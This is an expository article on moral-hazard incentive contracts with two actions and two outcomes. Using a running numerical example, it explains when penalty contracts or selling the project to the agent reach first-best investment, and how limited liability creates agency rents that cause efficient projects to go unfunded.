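# Incentive contracts with two actions and two outcomes: when hidden effort and hidden quality still allow first-best investment

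## The two actions, the two outcomes and the first-best benchmark

An incentive contract ties what one person earns to how a piece of work turns out. Economists study such contracts with the principal-agent model. The principal pays for a project and writes the contract, and the agent runs the project and makes choices that the principal cannot see. Examples include a bank and an entrepreneur who borrows from it, or a landowner and a tenant farmer.

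In the simplest version of the model, the agent chooses between two actions, working or shirking (or picking a good project or a bad one), and the project either succeeds or fails. The principal observes only the outcome. If the principal could observe everything, a worthwhile project would be funded and properly run. The question is whether pay that depends only on success can achieve the same result.

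In *The Theory of Incentives I*, a standard textbook, Laffont and Martimort (2001) trace the difficulty to two ingredients: the parties want different things, and one of them knows something the other does not. The problem needs both, because an agent who shared the principal's aims would need no incentives, and a principal who saw everything could write the right action into the contract. If work always led to success and shirking always led to failure, the outcome would reveal the action, and the principal could deter shirking by penalizing failure. But when a diligent agent sometimes fails and a lazy one sometimes succeeds, the principal has to base pay on an outcome that depends partly on chance.

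The principal offers a contract, which the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts then chooses an action the principal cannot observe. The project succeeds or fails, and the parties settle payment as the contract specifies for that outcome. Laffont and Martimort point out two simplifications. The offer is take-it-or-leave-it, so there is no bargaining, and a court enforces the contract faithfully. They admit that the assumption about the court is stronger than it looks, since judges may need incentives of their own.

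Economists distinguish two kinds of hidden information by when it arises. Moral hazard occurs when the agent takes an action, usually after signing the contract, that the principal cannot observe. Adverse selection occurs when the agent already has private information at signing, called the agent's type. Car insurance has both problems. Generous cover gives drivers less reason to be careful on the road, which is moral hazard, and drivers who know they are accident-prone have more reason to want it, which is adverse selection.

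Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a US insurer that offered possible discounts to drivers who let it track them for a while. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a digest of the study by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that volunteers made 30 percent fewer claims during the tracking than afterwards. This drop is mostly a change in behaviour, because it compares the same people in both periods. The volunteers were also safer drivers to begin with, which is a difference in type. The researchers estimated the programme's total gain at about $13 per driver per year, roughly two-thirds of it from safer driving and the rest from prices that better matched each driver's risk.

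The basic model has only moral hazard. The principal and agent have the same information when they sign the contract, including the chances of success. The agent then chooses an action that the principal cannot observe.

The idea of moral hazard comes from insurance. By Laffont and Martimort's account, Kenneth Arrow brought the term into economics in 1963, Stephen Ross wrote down the pure one-principal, one-agent problem in 1973, and James Mirrlees, Bengt Holmström, Steven Shavell, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart were among those who gave it its modern form over the following decade. The notation below comes from Holmstrom and Tirole's *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (1997). They wanted to explain why credit crunches hit firms with little capital hardest, and they credit earlier papers with the same basic model.

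### Notation and the running example

The project costs I, and it returns R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The good action gives a success probability of p_H, and the bad action gives a lower one, p_L.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| I | cost of the project | 60 |
| R | return after success (0 after failure) | 100 |
| p_H | chance of success after the good action | 0.8 |
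| p_L | chance of success after the bad action | 0.5 |
| Δp | p_H − p_L, the difference the good action makes | 0.3 |
| B | the agent's private benefit from the bad action | 9 |
| A | the agent's own money, or stake | left open |

The private benefit B measures temptation. It is whatever the agent gains from the bad action outside the contract, in money or in kind. Laffont and Martimort give the example of a manager who spends the firm's resources on perquisites when they could have gone on new engineers for the research lab. Holmstrom and Tirole note that B can equally stand for the opportunity cost of running the project diligently, meaning what the agent could have done with the time and attention. (Their own model has a second bad project with a smaller private benefit, which they need in order to give a monitoring bank something to do.)

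The arithmetic is the same whether the agent "shirks" or "chooses the bad project", provided that the bad action lowers the chance of success without changing the size of the return. Both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about average amounts and are indifferent between 10 for certain and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The interest rate is zero, so an investor who puts in 60 is content to get 60 back on average.

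### The first best

The first best is the investment and action that the parties would choose if everything were observable and enforceable. These choices maximize everyone's total gain, regardless of who gets it.

With the good action the project returns 100 four times in five, or 80 on average, and costs 60:

p_H·R − I = 80 − 60 = 20.

With the bad action it returns 50 on average, and the agent also enjoys the private benefit of 9:

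p_L·R + B − I = 50 + 9 − 60 = −1.

Not investing yields zero, so the first best is to invest and take the good action, for a joint gain of 20. The agent's benefit belongs in the sum because it is a real gain to one of the two parties, even if the principal would rather prevent it. In this example the bad project fails the test even with this benefit included.

Holmstrom and Tirole assume this ranking in their model, where the good project has positive net value and the bad one has negative net value even when B is included. If the agent is going to shirk, the parties are better off making no deal, because no way of sharing a loss of 1 can leave them both better off than they would be without a contract. The only contracts worth considering are therefore those that get the agent to take the good action.

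The assumption is stronger than what it takes for the good action to be the efficient one. Moving from the bad action to the good one adds Δp·R = 30 to the average return and costs the agent B. The good action is efficient as long as

B ≤ Δp·R = 30.

Spiegel derives the strict version of this inequality from the Holmstrom-Tirole assumption in *Corporate Finance*, a set of lecture slides on the same model. The inequality doesn't imply the assumption, however. At B = 20, the bad project is worth 50 + 20 − 60 = 10, which is better than doing nothing but less than the good project's 20. The bad project breaks even at B = 10, so the running example is quite close to that threshold. Above B = 30, the bad project is worth more than the good one. At B = 35, for example, it is worth 25, and a principal who could observe everything and cared about the joint gain would let the agent shirk.

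The stake A does not enter these sums because the project's value does not depend on who puts up the 60. The source of the funds matters only when the principal cannot see the action.

### Three conditions on a contract

The principal sees only success or failure, so a contract consists of two payments to the agent, w_S after success and w_F after failure. Both are net of anything the agent hands over at the start, so either can be negative. The bonus is w_S − w_F. To get a willing agent to take the good action, a contract must meet three conditions.

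The incentive condition requires that the agent gain at least as much from the good action as from the bad one, private benefit included:

p_H·w_S + (1 − p_H)·w_F ≥ p_L·w_S + (1 − p_L)·w_F + B.

By convention, the agent does what the principal prefers when the two sides are equal. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, defend this by arguing that a tiny change would make the agent strictly prefer that action.

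The participation condition requires that the agent gain at least as much from signing as from refusing. With the value of refusing set at zero, it is

p_H·w_S + (1 − p_H)·w_F ≥ 0.

The agent makes this comparison before anyone knows whether the project will succeed. A contract can therefore be worth signing even if the agent loses money after failure, provided the payment after success is large enough.

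Limited liability puts a floor under the agent's pay. Someone with A to lose cannot lose more than A:

w_S ≥ −A and w_F ≥ −A.

For an agent with no money, this means pay can never be negative. Dütting and colleagues adopt that version as standard, partly because it "rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions". Laffont and Martimort let the floor be any level below zero, so they can examine what happens as the agent gets richer. Much of the literature abbreviates the three conditions to IC, IR and LL, for incentive compatibility, individual rationality and limited liability. *Models of agency problems*, Jiang's teaching slides from Duke University, lists them under those names.

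None of the three protects the principal, who has a separate decision to make. The principal offers a contract only if the average return covers both the cost of the project and the agent's average pay:

p_H·R − I ≥ p_H·w_S + (1 − p_H)·w_F.

The left side is the joint gain of 20, so the principal goes ahead only if the agent's expected pay, net of any stake, is at most 20.

### Private benefit or cost of effort

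Half of the literature uses a disutility of effort instead of a private benefit from shirking. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the good action is effort, which gives the agent a disutility ψ, while shirking gives none. Their π₁ and π₀ are p_H and p_L, and setting ψ = B converts one form into the other.

The condition above rearranges to Δp·(w_S − w_F) ≥ B, which is the same whether B is a pleasure the agent gives up by working or a pain the agent takes on. In Laffont and Martimort's test, effort is efficient if the extra expected return is at least ψ. This is the inequality B ≤ Δp·R in different notation.

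What does change is the comparison with doing nothing. In the private-benefit form, a diligent agent who earned no pay would be exactly as well off as one who had refused the job. In the cost form that agent would be 9 worse off. Every total that involves running the project drops by 9:

| | Private benefit | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain, good action | 80 − 60 = 20 | 80 − 60 − 9 = 11 |
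| Joint gain, bad action | 50 + 9 − 60 = −1 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| Advantage of the good action | 21 | 21 |
| Incentive condition | Δp·(w_S − w_F) ≥ B | Δp·(w_S − w_F) ≥ B |
| Smallest agency rent when A = 0 | p_H·B/Δp = 24 | p_L·B/Δp = 15 |

The agency rent in the last row is what the agent earns above the outside option because pay cannot fall low enough after failure. The principal pays 24 on average in both forms, but the figure for the cost form subtracts the agent's effort cost of 9.

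Tirole (2005), in *The Theory of Corporate Finance*, makes the same conversion and notes that the two forms differ only in which projects count as worthwhile. A project is worthwhile if p_H·R is at least I in the private-benefit form, or at least I + B in the cost form. If the project cost 75 instead of 60, it would be worth 5 in the private-benefit form and −4 in the cost form. A reader who applied a result from the first form to the second without adjusting for B could therefore call an investment efficient when it isn't. The private-benefit form suits perks and pet projects, while the cost form suits hard work.

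### Two senses of restoring the first best

When economists say that a contract "restores the first best", they may mean only that the efficient investment goes ahead: the principal funds the project, the agent takes the good action, and together they gain 20. Or they may mean that the principal also keeps the whole 20. Dütting and colleagues note that a contract affects the size of the "pie", through the agent's choice of action, and also divides it. A contract that leaves 14 with the agent and 6 with the principal achieves the first-best investment, but gives the principal much less than the full gain.

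The sense an author has in mind often depends on who holds the bargaining power. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the principal makes the only offer and wants everything above the agent's outside option. In Tirole's, lenders compete, so they break even and the borrower, who is the agent, collects the project's full value. The contract still works in that case, because the right project was funded and it was well run.

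The two senses can also coincide. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, models a much richer problem, in which a scientist works unobserved on a drug of unknown promise and may privately find encouraging results. Hidden effort and a rule that payments to the scientist cannot be negative are the two frictions that shape the contract. Li notes that if either friction were absent, the principal could both get the first-best work schedule and take the entire surplus.

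With both frictions in place, whether a project goes ahead can depend on how its gain must be divided. If the agent must receive more than 20 to have good incentives, the principal turns down a project worth 20 that would go ahead in the first best. Holmstrom and Tirole are careful about calling this result inefficient, though. Moving money from investors to agents who lack capital would raise the total gain but leave the investors worse off, and a planner with no more information than the investors could not make everyone better off.

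## When the agent can bear a loss: the contract that reaches first best

Suppose the agent has plenty of money and a court will enforce any payment the contract requires from the agent. The principal can then keep the whole gain of 20 without seeing the action. The principal sets a bonus large enough to make the good action worthwhile for the agent, then lowers the pay in both outcomes until the agent is just willing to sign.

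### The smallest bonus that works

An agent who switches from the bad action to the good one raises the chance of earning the bonus by Δp and gives up the private benefit B. The incentive condition therefore comes down to

w_S − w_F ≥ B/Δp = 9/0.3 = 30.

In the lecture notes *Microeconomics 2*, Ray (2012) derives the same formula with a cost of effort in place of B. The bonus has to be more than three times B because the agent's choice changes the outcome only three times in ten. The project would succeed either way half the time and fail either way one time in five. A bonus of 20 would add only 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the agent's average pay, which is less than the benefit of 9 from shirking. If shirking were harder to detect from the outcome, with p_L at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the smallest sufficient bonus would be 90.

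The incentive condition concerns only the gap between the two payments, so the principal can still choose their level. Take a contract that pays 30 after success and nothing after failure, or 24 on average. If the principal takes 24 off both payments, the bonus is still 30 and the agent still has the same reason to work. The payments become

w_S = (1 − p_H)·B/Δp = 0.2 × 30 = 6,

w_F = −p_H·B/Δp = −0.8 × 30 = −24.

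The agent receives 6 after success and pays 24 after failure. On average, each action gives the agent exactly zero:

good action: 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 24 = 0,

bad action: 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 24 + 9 = 0.

The principal collects 80 on average, spends 60 and pays the agent nothing on average, so it keeps the full 20. The agent is indifferent between the two actions, and also between signing and refusing. If the principal would rather not rely on an indifferent agent to choose the good action, it can raise the bonus to 31 and the penalty to 24.80. The agent then strictly prefers the good action, and the principal still keeps 20.

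Laffont and Martimort get the same result in the cost-of-effort form. With their formulas, the agent receives 15 after success and pays 15 after failure. The expected payment is 9, which just covers the cost of effort. Subtracting that cost from each payment gives 6 and −24 again. The cash penalty is smaller in this form because 9 of the agent's loss of 24 is the cost of effort. Laffont and Martimort conclude that moral hazard "is not an issue with a risk neutral agent".

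### Selling the project to the agent

The other classic solution is to make the agent the owner. The principal pays the cost of 60 and sells the project to the agent for 80, and the agent keeps whatever it returns. The agent gains 20 if the project succeeds and loses 80 if it fails, which averages zero with the good action and 50 + 9 − 80 = −21 with the bad action. The principal gets 80 − 60 = 20 in either case.

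A sale makes the agent the residual claimant, the person who keeps what is left after all fixed payments. An owner who shirks gives up 30 of average return to gain 9. The same comparison makes the good action efficient, so the owner has no reason to choose differently from someone who cares about the joint gain.

Harris and Raviv (1979) proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*. Their argument starts with any contract, even one that uses direct observation of the agent's action, under which the principal receives c on average. If a risk-neutral agent instead keeps the whole return and pays c for certain, the principal is no worse off. The agent can take the same action and be as well off as before, and may find a better one. So the principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent. In the running example, a principal who saw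 everything would order the good action and collect 80 on average, so c is the sale price of 80.

The sale amounts to a bonus of 100, because the agent is 100 better off after success than after failure. It is one of many contracts that reach the first best. Any bonus of 30 or more will do, provided the agent's loss after failure is 0.8 times the bonus, so that average pay is zero:

| Bonus | Agent after success | Agent after failure | Agent's average, good action | Agent's average, bad action | Principal's average gain |
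|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (penalty contract) | 6 | −24 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | −40 | 0 | −6 | 20 |
| 100 (sale) | 20 | −80 | 0 | −21 | 20 |

Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, a survey of the theory, say more loosely that with a risk-neutral agent, any pay scheme with the right average is optimal. The scheme must still meet the incentive condition, which rules out a flat wage.

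An agent needs far more wealth to buy the business than to have the right incentives. An agent with 30 to lose could sign the penalty contract but couldn't cover the 80 that a failed purchase would cost. Even if a manager can't afford to buy the business, a penalty less than a third as large as that loss may be enough to get efficient effort.

The sale has an advantage for a principal who dislikes risk. Under the penalty contract, the principal gains 34 after success and loses 36 after failure, while the sale brings in 20 either way. Harris and Raviv allow for a risk-averse principal and set no minimum on the agent's pay, which helps explain why their proof leads to the sale rather than the smallest bonus. The principal also doesn't need to know B or p_L to set the sale price, as long as the good action is the efficient one.

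### Why the penalty costs the principal nothing

A diligent agent under the penalty contract still fails one time in five through bad luck and pays 24 each time, at an average cost of 0.2 × 24 = 4.80. The agent will sign only if the payment after success makes up for this, and a payment of 6 four times in five does, since 0.8 × 6 = 4.80. The principal collects the penalties and pays the rewards, which cancel out on average. Because both sides are risk-neutral, they value the penalty equally, and the principal can make it as large as incentives require without paying the agent extra to bear the risk.

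For the same reason, the principal's surplus does not fall when the private benefit B grows. If B rises from 9 to 15, the smallest bonus rises from 30 to 50, and the agent has to risk losing 40 instead of 24. The two payments move further apart, but average pay remains zero and the principal still keeps 20. An agent who takes the good action never receives the private benefit, so the principal doesn't have to pay for it on average.

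At B = 30, the smallest bonus reaches 100, and the penalty contract and the sale become the same contract. When B exceeds 30, the bad action is efficient. The principal can then fund the project, charge the agent a flat fee of B and let the agent shirk, for a surplus of 50 + B − 60 = B − 10. The principal's surplus is therefore constant at 20 up to B = 30 and rises with B after that.

The surplus stays constant over a range of B only when B is a private benefit. When B is a cost of effort, the principal has to compensate the agent for it, and the surplus falls one for one as B rises. But the first best falls by the same amount, so the hidden action still costs the principal nothing.

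### The other obstacle: an agent who dislikes risk

Three papers from 1979 examine how the agent's attitude to risk affects the best contract. Harris and Raviv proved the risk-neutral result above. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, worked out how the best fee schedule depends on both parties' attitudes to risk, both when the principal sees only the outcome and when there is also some evidence about the action. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2007) cite Shavell for the point that a linear contract, such as a sale, can be fully optimal when a risk-neutral agent has enough wealth. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, credited Harris and Raviv with the risk-neutral case and proved that with a risk-averse agent the best available contract is strictly worse than the first best.

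A risk-averse agent minds a one-in-five chance of losing 24 more than a certain loss of 4.80. The agent therefore asks for extra pay, called a risk premium, to accept the gamble, and the principal gets nothing in return for it. Flat pay would remove the risk, but also the agent's reason to work. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would be a flat payment for an effort of 1. When the owner sees only how long the machine runs, pay has to rise with the running time, and the repairman's effort under the best contract is only one half.

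Laffont and Martimort put a price on the problem in a two-outcome example. They suppose that giving the agent a utility of u takes u + r·u²/2 in money, where r measures aversion to risk. Hiding the action then costs the principal an extra

r·B²·p_H(1 − p_H) / (2Δp²) = 72r,

with B = 9 now standing for a cost of effort. At r = 0.02 the extra cost is 1.44, and the principal's surplus drops from 10.19 to 8.75. The project still goes ahead, but one that cost 70 instead of 60 would not, although it would be just worth funding if the principal could see the action.

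The formula also gives zero when p_H = 1, however risk-averse the agent is, because the good action then always succeeds, so a diligent agent never pays the penalty and bears no risk. Holmstrom's proof leaves out cases like this, in which some outcomes can occur only if the agent shirks.

### What to check before relying on the contract

With a risk-neutral agent, r is zero and this extra cost disappears, but the penalty contract can still fail in practice if the parties disagree about the odds. Harris and Raviv assume shared beliefs and do not analyze the harder case of disagreement. If the agent thinks the good action succeeds only 70 percent of the time, he expects to lose 10 on average from the purchase at 80 and refuses it. Under the penalty contract, he expects to lose 3 on average if he works and zero if he shirks. An agent who signed it would therefore shirk, and the principal would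 lose 1 on average. The parties also need to sign before the agent learns anything private about the project's quality.

The designer should then find out whether anyone can enforce the penalty. In Ray's version of the model, the agent can always walk away from the job if pay falls below what other work offers, so even a rich agent may escape the penalty. Ray also describes James Mirrlees's result that, in projects with many possible outcomes, threatening an enormous penalty after a very unlikely outcome can come as close as one likes to the first best, even with a risk-averse agent. Ray objects that nobody can actually pay a fine of, say, 500 million euros. The law may restrict rewards as well. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo mention the European Union's cap on bankers' bonuses, which limits variable pay to 100 percent of fixed pay. A contract that pays 6 after success and takes 24 after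 failure has no positive fixed pay from which to calculate such a cap.

To avoid having to collect money from the agent later, the principal can charge 24 at the start, then pay 30 after success and nothing after failure. The net payments are the same as before, but now the agent has to trust the principal to pay.

So it matters that a court can verify the outcome. Laffont and Martimort treat the case where both parties know the outcome but no court can verify it as a separate problem. Under the penalty contract, a principal who could pass off a success as a failure would gain 30, by collecting 24 instead of paying 6. An agent who has bought the project and paid in advance doesn't face this risk, because the price is the same whatever happens. The court then has less to verify, but the agent needs 80 instead of 24.

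Finally, the agent must be able to pay the penalty after a failure, not just on the day of signing. The smallest penalty that leaves the principal with the full 20 is 24, so an agent with only 23 to lose cannot pay it.

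## When the agent cannot pay for failure: the rent and the investments that are lost

An agent with no money cannot pay the penalty of 24 or any other penalty, so pay can never fall below zero. The principal has to create the whole incentive with a reward for success. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* (1983), an early analysis of the problem, mentions other reasons for such a floor: bankruptcy clauses, terms that allow a party to break a contract, and corporate charters that limit a shareholder's loss to the value of the shares.

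The incentive condition still requires a bonus of B/Δp = 30. The principal wants the level of pay to be as low as possible, so it pays nothing after failure:

w_F = 0, w_S = B/Δp = 30.

An agent who takes the good action then earns, on average,

p_H·B/Δp = 0.8 × 30 = 24.

Refusing the contract would bring the agent zero, so all 24 is agency rent. The participation condition no longer matters. An agent who signs and shirks enjoys the private benefit and can't lose money, and the incentive condition gives a diligent agent at least as much. The principal is left with

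p_H·(R − B/Δp) − I = 0.8 × 70 − 60 = −4.

The project is worth 20, but getting the agent to run it well would cost the principal 24, so the principal turns it down.

The project would still go unfunded if the agent had more bargaining power. Even with many investors competing to fund it, each would need 60 back on average, and the most any of them could collect while leaving the agent a reason to work is 0.8 × 70 = 56, which economists call the pledgeable income. Projects like this one are worth funding at any cost up to 80, but investors will fund them only up to 56. If the cost stays at 60, a success has to return 105 before anyone invests, compared with 75 in the first best.

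### Where the 24 comes from

A shirking agent under this contract enjoys the benefit of 9 and still collects the bonus half the time, which is worth another 15. The principal has to make honest work pay at least as well, so the rent is 9 + 15 = 24. In symbols,

p_H·B/Δp = B + p_L·B/Δp.

*Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) compares the principal to a monopsonist, a sole buyer who must pay the same price for every unit. Here the principal buys chances of success at a price of 30. Good work adds 0.3 to the chance of success, which costs the principal 30 × 0.3 = 9. But the principal can't tell an earned success from a lucky one, so it also pays 30 × 0.5 = 15 for successes it would have had anyway. A monopsonist buys too little because each increase in the price applies to everything it buys, and the principal buys too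 little effort for the same reason.

Ray considers an extreme case in which the good action always succeeds and the bad one always fails, so nobody gets a bonus by luck. The principal still has to pay a bonus of B, because an agent who is caught shirking loses only the pay and keeps the private benefit. With B = 9, the project would go ahead only if it were worth at least 9. In the cost-of-effort form, this remaining rent disappears because B only compensates the agent for effort.

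### How fast the principal's surplus falls

In the running example, the principal's surplus from a well-run project is 20 − (8/3)·B. The surplus reaches zero at B = 7.5, but the good project remains the efficient choice up to B = 30.

| B | Bonus | Agency rent | Principal's surplus if it invests | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
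| 7.5 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 9 | 30 | 24 | −4 | 20 |
| 15 | 50 | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| 30 | 100 | 80 | −60 | 20 |

With a rich agent, the principal's surplus stayed at 20 over this entire range. If the agent has no money, the principal does not invest when B is between 7.5 and 30, so the gain of 20 is lost.

The slope of the surplus line is −p_H/Δp, which equals −(1 + p_L/Δp). When B rises by 1, the principal must pay 1 more on average to offset the greater temptation to shirk, plus another p_L/Δp because an agent who shirks still receives the larger bonus with probability p_L. The line is therefore steeper than −1 whenever the bad action has any chance of success.

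This comparison with −1 matters most when B is a cost of effort. The first-best surplus is then 20 − B, so it falls one for one with B and reaches zero at B = 20. The principal pays the agent the same amount in both forms, so its surplus still reaches zero at B = 7.5. The range of lost investment is shorter, from B = 7.5 to B = 20, and it exists because the principal's surplus falls faster than the project's value.

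A large private benefit doesn't help the principal either. Once B exceeds 30, shirking is efficient, and a rich agent would pay a fee of B to be allowed to shirk. A penniless agent can't pay up front, and the private benefit gives him no cash to pay with later, so the principal would invest 60 and get back 50.

### A bad action that succeeds more often

Temptation can also grow because shirking becomes less risky. If B stays at 9 and p_L rises, the rent is 7.2/(0.8 − p_L), which reaches 20 at p_L = 0.44.

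| p_L | Bonus | Agency rent | Principal's surplus with the bonus | Principal's surplus with no bonus | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 9 | 11 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 12 | 8 | −40 | 20 |
| 0.44 | 25 | 20 | 0 | −16 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 24 | −4 | −10 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 36 | −16 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 72 | −52 | 10 | 20 |

The surplus with the bonus now falls slowly at first and then very fast, instead of linearly, because the principal can infer less and less about the action from the outcome as p_L approaches p_H.

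Above p_L = 0.6, the principal makes money even from a badly run project, so it invests, pays no bonus and lets the agent shirk. Ray distinguishes the loss when the agent puts in too little effort from the loss when the parties make no deal at all. The loss from low effort can be much smaller. At p_L = 0.7 the principal gains 10 and the agent 9, which is only 1 short of the first best, whereas between 0.44 and 0.6 nobody invests and the parties lose all 20. Above 0.71 the bad action becomes the efficient one, so no surplus is lost when the principal allows it.

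### When the cost is already sunk

Suppose the principal has already spent the 60 and can't get it back. The factory stands, say, and the only remaining question is how to pay the manager. Without a bonus the manager shirks and the project returns 50 on average. With one, the principal keeps 80 − (8/3)·B. It therefore pays for good work as long as

80 − (8/3)·B ≥ 50, or B ≤ 11.25.

Once the project exists, the principal keeps 56 with the bonus at B = 9, so the bonus is worth paying despite the rent it gives the agent. But a principal who anticipates that rent won't build, because 56 doesn't cover the 60 that building costs.

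When B is between 11.25 and 30, the principal lets the agent shirk, even though good work would be efficient. The loss is smaller than for a new investment. At B = 15, for example, the parties together get 50 + 15 = 65 instead of 80.

Laffont and Martimort analyze this case in the cost-of-effort form, with no initial investment. Their Proposition 4.2 gives the best contract for inducing effort when the agent can lose at most some fixed amount. If that amount is small, the agent loses all of it after failure, and the payment after success is ψ/Δπ higher than the payment after failure, where ψ is the cost of effort and Δπ is their notation for Δp. For an agent with nothing to lose, the payments are again 0 and 30, and the rent is π₀ψ/Δπ = 15.

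Proposition 4.3 draws the consequence that the principal induces effort less often than it would in the first best. Effort is efficient if the extra return it brings, Δp·R, is at least ψ. The principal wants it only if

Δp·R ≥ p_H·ψ/Δp.

With ψ = 9, the extra return of 30 clears both hurdles, which are 9 and 24. If it were 20, effort would be efficient and the principal would do without it. Holding the extra return at 30 and letting ψ rise gives the same cut-off as before, 11.25. (Laffont and Martimort use the letter B for the extra return, so a reader who moves between their book and the notation here can easily go wrong.)

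To find how large this loss can get, Balmaceda and colleagues divide the first-best total by the total under the contract the principal chooses. With two effort levels, the ratio can't exceed 1 + Δp/p_H, or 1.375 in the running example. The example reaches that limit when the cost of effort is just above 11.25, where the first-best total is 80 − 11.25 = 68.75 and the principal's contract yields 50. The loss is limited because the principal forgoes effort only when it is expensive, and expensive effort adds less to the total.

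Since Δp can't exceed p_H, the ratio is at most 2 with two effort levels. With more levels, the worst-case ratio can be as high as the number of levels. These bounds don't limit the loss when the principal still has to spend the 60. The alternative to a well-run project is then no project, and the parties lose its entire value.

Having only two actions also makes the choice starker than it often is. When Ray lets the agent choose any amount of effort, the rent rises smoothly with the effort the principal asks for. The principal asks for less than the efficient amount, stopping where a little more effort would add as much to the agent's cost and rent combined as to the return.

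### Why the agent cannot bid the rent away

A job that pays 24 more than the alternative should attract many applicants. In most markets they would compete until the surplus was gone, and a rich agent would pay up to 24 for the position. An applicant with no money cannot pay up front and can only promise to work for less.

Suppose an agent offers to do the job for a bonus of 25. If the agent worked, the principal would break even, since 0.8 × 75 = 60. But the agent would shirk, because working would add only 0.3 × 25 = 7.50 to the agent's average pay, while shirking brings 9. The principal would then lose 60 − 0.5 × 75 = 22.50, so it does better to reject the offer. A promise to return part of the bonus later has the same problem, because the agent would count the repayment when deciding whether to work.

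Economists apply similar reasoning to wages. Balmaceda and colleagues list efficiency wages among the standard uses of the moral-hazard model. These wages are above the going rate, which gives workers a reason not to shirk. An unemployed worker who offers to take less pay may in effect be offering to work less hard.

### Why a transfer causes a real loss

The rent itself does not reduce the total surplus. If the principal funded the project at B = 9, it would lose 4 and the agent would gain 24, for the same total of 20 as in the first best. The surplus is lost because the principal considers only its own payoff and so declines to fund the project.

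The agent would gladly give up 4 to get the project started and would still be 20 ahead. But, as with bidding for the job, the agent has no money before the project succeeds, and taking the 4 out of the bonus afterwards would undo the incentive. An outsider could make the deal possible by giving the principal 4, far less than the 20 the deal creates, though someone would still have to bear that cost.

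Sappington found a related loss in a model where output can vary and the agent learns how productive the conditions are after signing but before choosing how hard to work. If the agent could bear any loss, having him pay the principal a fixed fee would lead to efficient output in all conditions, as Harris and Raviv had shown. Sappington instead lets the agent quit without penalty after seeing the conditions. The principal then asks for less than the efficient output in all conditions except the best and those so poor that producing nothing is efficient.

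In Sappington's numerical example, good and poor conditions are equally likely, and efficient output is 2 in good conditions and 1/2 in poor ones. An agent in good conditions could pretend that they were poor and produce 1/2 with little effort, so the principal must pay extra to get the full 2. To reduce this extra payment, the principal asks for only 2/7 in poor conditions, which makes pretending less attractive. The payment for an output of 2 then falls from 19/16 to 52/49 (about 1.19 to 1.06). On average, the principal's gain rises from 0.53 to 0.57, while the joint gain falls from 0.625 to about 0.60. The principal accepts a smaller joint gain to increase its own, just as it does when it leaves a good project unfunded.

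### What changes with more than two outcomes

When a project can only succeed or fail, success is the only outcome to reward. The agent's 30 out of 100 could be a 30 percent share of the return, or what is left after repaying a debt of 70. With more outcomes, these two contracts pay the agent differently, and the principal has to decide which results to reward.

Suppose the project can return 0, 80 or 120. These returns have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 under the good action, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the bad action. With the good action, the project still returns 80 on average. If the principal pays 30 for either of the better results, the rent is 24, as before. But a return of 80 is equally likely under both actions, so paying for it adds no incentive. A bonus of 30 for a return of 120 alone gives the same incentive and costs only 0.4 × 30 = 12. The principal's surplus becomes 80 − 12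 − 60 = 8, and the project goes ahead.

Laffont and Martimort prove the general rule for two actions. The principal should pay only for the outcome that most strongly indicates good work, the one with the largest Δp as a fraction of its probability under the good action. In one of their examples, work makes three outcomes equally likely, while shirking leads to the middle one two-thirds of the time. The principal should then pay the same for the worst outcome as for the best and nothing for the middle one, so an agent who expects the middle outcome would gain by sabotaging the project to bring about the worst.

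The rule also fails when output can take any value in a range. The principal would reward only the highest value, which almost never occurs, so the bonus would have to be infinite. Balmaceda and colleagues call this implausible, though they use the rule when the number of outcomes is limited.

Innes (1990) made the problem more realistic by restricting what the investor can pay and receive. If neither side can pay out more than the project earns, the best contract gives the agent nothing below some threshold and the entire output above it. But an investor would then prefer a result just below the threshold to one just above. Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003) point out in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics* that the investor could sabotage the firm to make its results look worse, or the entrepreneur could secretly borrow money to make them look better. Innes therefore also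 required that the investor's receipts never fall as output rises. With this restriction and risk-neutral parties, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the investor takes everything up to a fixed sum and the agent keeps the rest.

In the three-outcome example, the bonus for a return of 120 is already a debt contract. The agent owes 90, so the investor takes all of a return of 80, and the agent keeps 30 from a return of 120. Debt gives strong incentives because the agent gets nothing from mediocre results. Dewatripont and colleagues point out that this also makes debt a poor way to share risk with a risk-averse entrepreneur.

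Debt still doesn't guarantee the first best. Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Project Design*, credit Innes with showing how effort remains distorted under limited liability. When extra effort makes default less likely, part of the benefit goes to the lender, and the agent has no reason to count that part. Debt is also not always the best form of contract once the assumptions about output change. Poblete and Spulber (2012), in *The form of incentive contracts*, find that debt is best if their measure of the return to incentives rises as conditions improve, and that a capped bonus is best if it falls.

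### How to recognize the problem

Rejecting a project because of the rent can look the same as rejecting a bad project. The designer can tell the two apart by first calculating the joint gain, p_H·R − I, minus any cost of effort to the agent. If the joint gain is negative, no pay scheme will make the project worthwhile. If it is positive but the principal would still lose money after paying p_H·B/Δp, the parties are losing an efficient investment.

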